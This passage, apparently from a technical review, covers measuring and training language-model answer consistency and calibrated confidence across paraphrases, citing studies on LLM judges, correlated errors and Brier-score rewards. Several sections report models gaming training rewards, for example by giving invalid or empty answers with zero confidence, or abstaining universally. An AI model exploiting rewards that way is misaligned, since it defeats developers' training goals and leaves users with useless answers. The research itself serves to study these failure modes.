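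Measured stability also depends on how answers are matched. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid matching exaggerated their sensitivity to prompts, because it marked correct answers as wrong when they were in an unexpected form. Much of the apparent instability disappeared when a language model judged the answers. The study's conclusion that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation still seems too strong. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and GPT-4.1 still gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 15% of its paraphrase sets in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

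Language-model judges are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded judges' instructions with little change in meaning, and found that agreement between the resulting verdicts ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.7. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses under two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than deciding whether "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" match. But an unstable judge can make a stable model look unstable, so testers should check the judge on pairs of answers that people have labelled.

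A lenient judge can let a model raise its agreement by being vague, for example by accepting "a city in Australia" as equivalent to both Canberra and Sydney. Requiring each answer to entail the other, as Farquhar and colleagues did, prevents this.

### Without known answers

Agreement, kappa, vote share, entropy and POSIX don't require an answer key, but none of them can distinguish a model that is always right from one that has a different wrong answer for each question and repeats it every time. Gorbett and colleagues prove a general version of this for pairs of claims where exactly one is true. If two models both accept one claim and reject the other, swapping which claim is true turns a shared right answer into a shared error without changing anything the tester can observe. Without further assumptions, the tester can't tell which it is from any amount of unlabelled data.

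Contradictions are evidence of error even when the tester doesn't know which claim is false. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use this to calculate a *consistency floor*, the share of pairs on which two models both accept both claims. The models' rate of shared error can't be lower than this. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs out of 100, and in six of those ten they both accept the true claim too. The floor is 6%, but the actual rate of shared error is 10%. The floor leaves out the other four pairs because at least one model doesn't contradict itself on them.

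Training a model to be consistent weakens this check. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes trained on both claims of each pair with probes trained on only one. Depending on the dataset, the floor revealed 20 to 98% of the shared errors for probes trained on one claim, and 5 to 77% for probes trained on both. Training on both claims had taught the probes to accept one and reject the other, so when they erred, they more often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Agreement training could hide a language model's errors from contradiction checks in the same way.

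Another option is to compare the model with other models. This helps only when their errors differ. The share of the better model's errors that disagreement exposes is

1 − (rate at which both models make the error) / (better model's error rate)

Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and another accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same 0.5% of false claims, so disagreement between them exposes 90% of the better model's errors. Disagreement exposes none of those errors if the weaker model shares them all. With the probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested, disagreement exposed about 40% on average.

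Even models with no obvious connection often share wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

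Adding more models doesn't solve this. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two. A better use of a second model is to choose which answers a person should check. These include answers on which the models disagree and some on which they agree. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes both accepted by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. The ranking had an AUROC of up to 0.77 for finding shared errors, but the AUROC of methods of this kind fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets.

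No label-free measure can count repeated falsehoods, so the tester needs the correct answers to some of the questions. A small random sample of the questions on which the model is unanimous is enough to estimate roughly how often those answers are wrong. If a person checks 100 of them and finds no errors, the true error rate is very probably below about 3%, however many questions the model has answered. If 12 are wrong, a similar share of the model's other unanimous answers is probably wrong too, including answers whose errors no rewording of the questions would have revealed.

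## Training for stability while keeping doubt visible

Developers usually judge a model's responses one at a time, which can hide some faults. A reply that agrees with one user may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite opinion. *Position* (2026), by Pres, Li and colleagues, therefore argues that developers should score groups of related responses together and train models to be consistent. Their framework covers calibration as well as agreement across wordings, and it identifies where consistency must be supplemented from outside the model.

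### A general objective for consistency

Let x₁ to xₙ be related inputs, such as several wordings of a question, and let y₁ to yₙ be the model's responses. Training maximizes the average value of

φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

where φ is 0 if the responses are related in the required way and −1 if they aren't. For two paraphrases, the answers must mean the same thing. For two contradictory claims, a model that accepts one must reject the other.

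For paraphrases, the average of φ is agreement minus 1, so this objective favours certainty just as agreement does. The split model has an agreement of 0.52, so it scores −0.48.

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine φ with an ordinary training objective:

- A *hard constraint* allows only models that are perfectly consistent, and chooses the one that does best on the ordinary objective. Normal training can't enforce such a rule, so in practice a developer would discard inconsistent responses while the model is in use.
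- A *soft constraint* maximizes the ordinary objective plus λ times the average of φ. A small λ lets the model give up some consistency in order to be right more often. Con-RAG's sum of similarity and accuracy rewards has this form.
- *Posterior regularization* finds the consistent distribution of responses that is closest to the model's current one, and moves the model towards it. Researchers usually approximate this by sampling responses, keeping the consistent sets and fine-tuning on them.

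None of the three methods guarantees truthfulness. Five wordings that all produce the wrong answer "Sydney" would pass the filter in posterior regularization. In the other two methods, an ordinary objective that includes the right answer can penalize this error. But Pres and colleagues also allow one that only keeps the model close to its starting point, which would preserve the error.

Pres and colleagues treat calibration as consistency between what a model states about itself and what it does. The model states its chance q of answering a question correctly, then answers it N times. A proper scoring rule compares q with the fraction of right answers, so a model that states 60% and gets 12 of 20 right has the best possible score. They note that this objective needs correct answers from an outside source because the model can't grade its own. Without them, q could only be compared with the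 share of answers that match the most common one, and a model that always answered "Sydney" would score best by stating 100%.

They concede that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be helpful. They therefore recommend also rewarding helpful, specific answers when training for consistency, or limiting how far the model moves from its original behavior. They accept that consistency could make a model harmfully rigid on tasks where the answer should depend on context, but do not settle when this would happen. They aim to correct particular inconsistencies rather than make models perfectly consistent.

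They argue that a model can check whether two responses agree more easily than it can write a consistent response, so models could supply the training signal cheaply. That seems right, but a model can correctly judge that two responses of "Sydney" agree without checking whether "Sydney" is the right answer.

### Matching probabilities across wordings

Training a model to give the same probabilities across wordings, rather than the same sampled answers, removes the pressure towards certainty. Pinneri and Louizos trained their guard models this way, and calibration improved on average. But matching probabilities doesn't prevent a model from ignoring the question.

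Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tried to make MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, give consistent answers to paraphrased questions. In one case, the model gave "yes" a probability close to 100% when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs). When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it gave "yes" only a 35% probability, counting only yes and no. They trained the model to minimize the KL divergence between its yes-or-no probabilities under two wordings of the same question, averaged over both directions. The model soon answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

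The researchers then added the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability under each wording, with equal weight, and trained on 500 question pairs. A *flip* is a change between yes and no when the question is reworded.

| Chest X-ray questions | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data (158) | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
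| A Spanish dataset (250) | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

The changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, so known answers prevented the collapse without clearly making the model more accurate. The model's probabilities also became much more similar across wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan left calibration to future work, and it could have worsened, because the added term rewards certainty in the correct answer.

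Stability can also fail to carry over to new wordings. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning four models on tasks with known answers. One method, which matched the models' probabilities across prompt templates, made the models consistent on the wordings used in training but not on new ones.

Sadrieh also found that different wordings pushed 57% of a model's weights in opposite directions, and that ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the size of the updates. One of Sadrieh's solutions averages only the updates that point in the majority direction for each weight. In fully fine-tuned models, this and a related method nearly halved the variance across wordings for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Since every update comes from a known answer, an error can't determine the majority direction just because the model often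 repeats it.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) comes closest to testing the average prediction across wordings as a training target. A teacher model combines its predictions from several prompts, and a student learns to reproduce the result from a single prompt. On SST2, a film-review sentiment dataset, the choice of prompt barely affected the student's calibration. On another dataset, calibration error ranged from 0.048 to 0.097 depending on the prompt, so training on the combined predictions didn't always make confidence equally reliable across wordings.

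Models can learn to reproduce a spread of probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to sample from specified mathematical distributions. The models improved on kinds of distribution they hadn't trained on, though some became worse at arithmetic. Sampling from a specified distribution is easier than keeping an honest 60–40 split between Canberra and Sydney, because the model has to get the proportions of that split from its own knowledge.

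A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on its majority answers and another on its average probabilities, using the same questions. Comparing the two copies' calibration on new wordings would show how much doubt training on average probabilities preserves.

### Rewarding correctness and honest confidence

Training with known answers discourages a model from repeating errors, but rewarding only correctness also encourages it to be certain. Developers can slow this growth in certainty, for example by limiting the margin between preferred and rejected answers in preference training, or they can reward the model for stating its doubt accurately.

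Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier score with its sign reversed. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

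If the evidence supports Canberra at 60% and Sydney at 40%, the expected rewards are:

| Behavior | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always answer Canberra, state 60% | 0.36 |
| Answer each city in proportion, state 60% or 40% | 0.28 |
| Always answer Canberra, state 100% | 0.20 |
| Always answer Sydney, state 40% | 0.16 |

The best behavior is to keep the answer stable while stating doubt about it. A reward for correctness alone would give 0.6 for always answering Canberra, whatever confidence the model stated.

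If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, answering Canberra and honestly stating 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% would earn zero. Honest answers would earn more than deliberate errors only when their chance of being right was above about 65%. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is never larger than the reward for being correct.

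Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem with a simple prediction task. A model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% under the Brier score. The logarithmic score didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA, so the danger depends on the task.

For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. They removed one needed paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets, covering factual knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense. The table below also includes three alternatives:

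| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other calibration error | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, then a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness, then confidence statements only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
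| Correctness plus credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the combined reward produced HotpotQA accuracy almost as high as rewarding correctness alone, with much better calibration. It also transferred best to the other datasets, though its calibration error of 0.21 is still large. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term and applied the Brier reward to the whole response, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score but zero accuracy.

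The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Without the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and asking a model trained for correctness to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results were similar for OLMo-2-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the combined reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.23, versus 0.36 with correctness alone. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, its calibration error on similar problems was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness alone. Its accuracy on other subjects was slightly lower with the combined reward, at 50.9% versus 52.5%.

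Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences contradicted each other across repeated samples. If only one answer can be correct, the average confidences in the different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. A model that states 80% when it answers Canberra and 70% when it answers Sydney must be overconfident in at least one of them. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than when the model was trained for correctness alone.

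These tests repeated questions without rewording them. The reward should favour the same answer under every wording, because the evidence that Canberra is Australia's capital doesn't depend on how someone asks. But the reward doesn't compare answers across wordings, so the model could still answer Canberra with 90% confidence under one wording and Sydney with 60% under another. Adding a term that rewards agreement across wordings might correct this, if the correctness term is strong enough to stop the model from earning more reward by repeating an error.

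### Skipping questions and abstaining

A developer without an answer key can train only on questions where a clear majority of the model's answers agree, as Flip-Flop Consistency does. A higher threshold, such as 80% instead of 50%, would exclude more doubtful questions but keep the errors that the model repeats most consistently, which were common in Ding's study. Checking the majority answers with a tool could remove some of these errors, at least in mathematics.

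Skipping a question also doesn't guarantee that the model will remain unsure about it, because training on the other questions changes the same weights and could teach the model to sound certain in general. A useful next test would compare the spread of answers to skipped questions before and after training.

Another option is to train the model to consistently answer "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong. Rewarding agreement alone can't teach a model when to abstain, because abstaining on every question would also earn the maximum reward. Pres and colleagues warn about this excessive caution.

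The abstention reward in the table above gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. A model does best by answering when its chance of being right is above 50% and abstaining when it is below. Because the reward depends on correctness, it can also teach a model to abstain on a question that it always answers in the same wrong way, which a rule based on disagreement would miss.

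This reward led to worse calibration than the Brier version. Damani and colleagues point out that it teaches a model only which side of 50% its confidence is on. They also suggest that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and miss the chance to improve. But they tested the model with a prompt that told it never to abstain, so the comparison doesn't show how well it chose when to answer.

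Letting a model abstain doesn't by itself make it stable. If a model considers only the answer Canberra, gives it a probability of 90%, 60% and 30% under three wordings of a question, and answers only above 50%, it will answer under the first two wordings and abstain under the third. Averaging the probabilities before applying the threshold gives 60%, so it would answer Canberra each time. If the average were 40%, it would abstain each time. Training the model to match these averaged decisions would combine stability with caution. However, a wrong answer that the model favors under every wording would still have a high average, so choosing the threshold would require some questions with known answers.

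### Teaching a model to state doubt measured in advance

Agreement training removes variation that indicates doubt, but a developer could measure that variation first and teach the model to express that doubt in words. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B this way, though they weren't trying to make answers more stable.

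They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and recorded the share that matched the most common one. They used an answer key to find how often majority answers with that share were correct. On MMLU-Pro, for example, a share of eight out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. They then trained the model on text that gave its majority answer and stated the corresponding accuracy as its confidence, with up to five percentage points of random noise added. The noise made the stated confidences more varied but had little effect on calibration.

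GPT-4.1 mini trained on three sets of questions together, and the researchers tested it on new questions from those sets and on three other subjects:

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (trained) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (trained) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trained) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
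| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA, medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench, law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The very large errors before training are partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which lowered majority-answer accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 54% to 31%. After training, discrimination improved on all three new subjects, though by less than on the trained ones. Calibration improved in medicine and law but worsened on TruthfulQA.

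The skill didn't transfer to a different way of expressing confidence. In a second task, the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to state a percentage didn't reliably improve these choices, so that training doesn't necessarily give a model a general ability to judge what it knows. Training on the choices didn't improve its stated confidence either. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1 mini's performance on each in the new subjects. Its calibration error fell to 0.15 in medicine and law and to 0.13 on TruthfulQA, which was still higher than before any training. For Llama, training on both improved the stated confidences but made the comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

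The main weakness is the training target, because vote share can greatly overstate how often answers are right. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini to state its vote share without converting it to an accuracy, calibration error was 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.25 on TriviaQA. The vote shares still ranked questions reasonably well, with AUROC about the same as with the conversion.

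Converting vote shares to accuracies corrects this only on average. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 100 questions and is right on 70. Each answer gets a confidence target of 70%, which is perfectly calibrated for the group. But the 30 wrong answers get the same target as the 70 right ones, so AUROC within the group is 0.5. The same vote share can also correspond to different accuracies in different subjects. This could explain the result on TruthfulQA, where questions are built around misconceptions, although the model's low accuracy on the training questions could have had a similar effect.

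Since the conversion needs an answer key anyway, a developer could use the key to score each answer separately, as Damani and colleagues did. Their reward encourages a model to state lower confidence in a repeated error than in a repeated correct answer, though the model may still have trouble telling the two apart on new questions.

Measuring the model's doubt across several wordings of a question could also improve the training target. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers to paraphrased questions improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Raising the temperature also improved calibration, but it made answers less accurate.

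*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) applies the training loss only to the words that express uncertainty, so training can change how the model states its doubt without directly rewarding changes to its answers. The model is trained to match its stated uncertainty to the spread of a group of sampled responses, and the paper found that how this spread is measured matters. A general measure of meaning may treat 52 and 53 as nearly the same answer, although at most one is correct. *SAGE* therefore combines similarity of meaning with a check on whether the final answers are equivalent. On TriviaQA, among the half of answers with the least stated uncertainty, 65% were correct, compared with 54% when semantic entropy was the target. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer would still learn to state little uncertainty about it.

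The order of training matters too. In the earlier example with 100 questions, a developer could first record how often the majority answers are right, then train the model to give its majority answer under every wording, stating 80% confidence on 60 of the questions and 60% on the rest. The model would then be completely stable with no loss of calibration or discrimination. If the developer waits until after agreement training to check accuracy, every vote share is 100%. At best, the developer could then use an answer key to convert them all to 72%, the overall accuracy, which would be calibrated but leave AUROC at 0.5.

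Steyvers and colleagues used nearly this combination when they trained models on text that paired majority answers with stated doubt. Accuracy stayed about the same, and they didn't report whether the answers became more stable under rewording. The stated confidence would also have to be stable. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was about equally well calibrated under five versions of a prompt. That is encouraging, but calibration is measured across many answers, so confidence in individual answers can change with the wording even when calibration doesn't. Meyer and colleagues saw such changes when they reworded the request for confidence.
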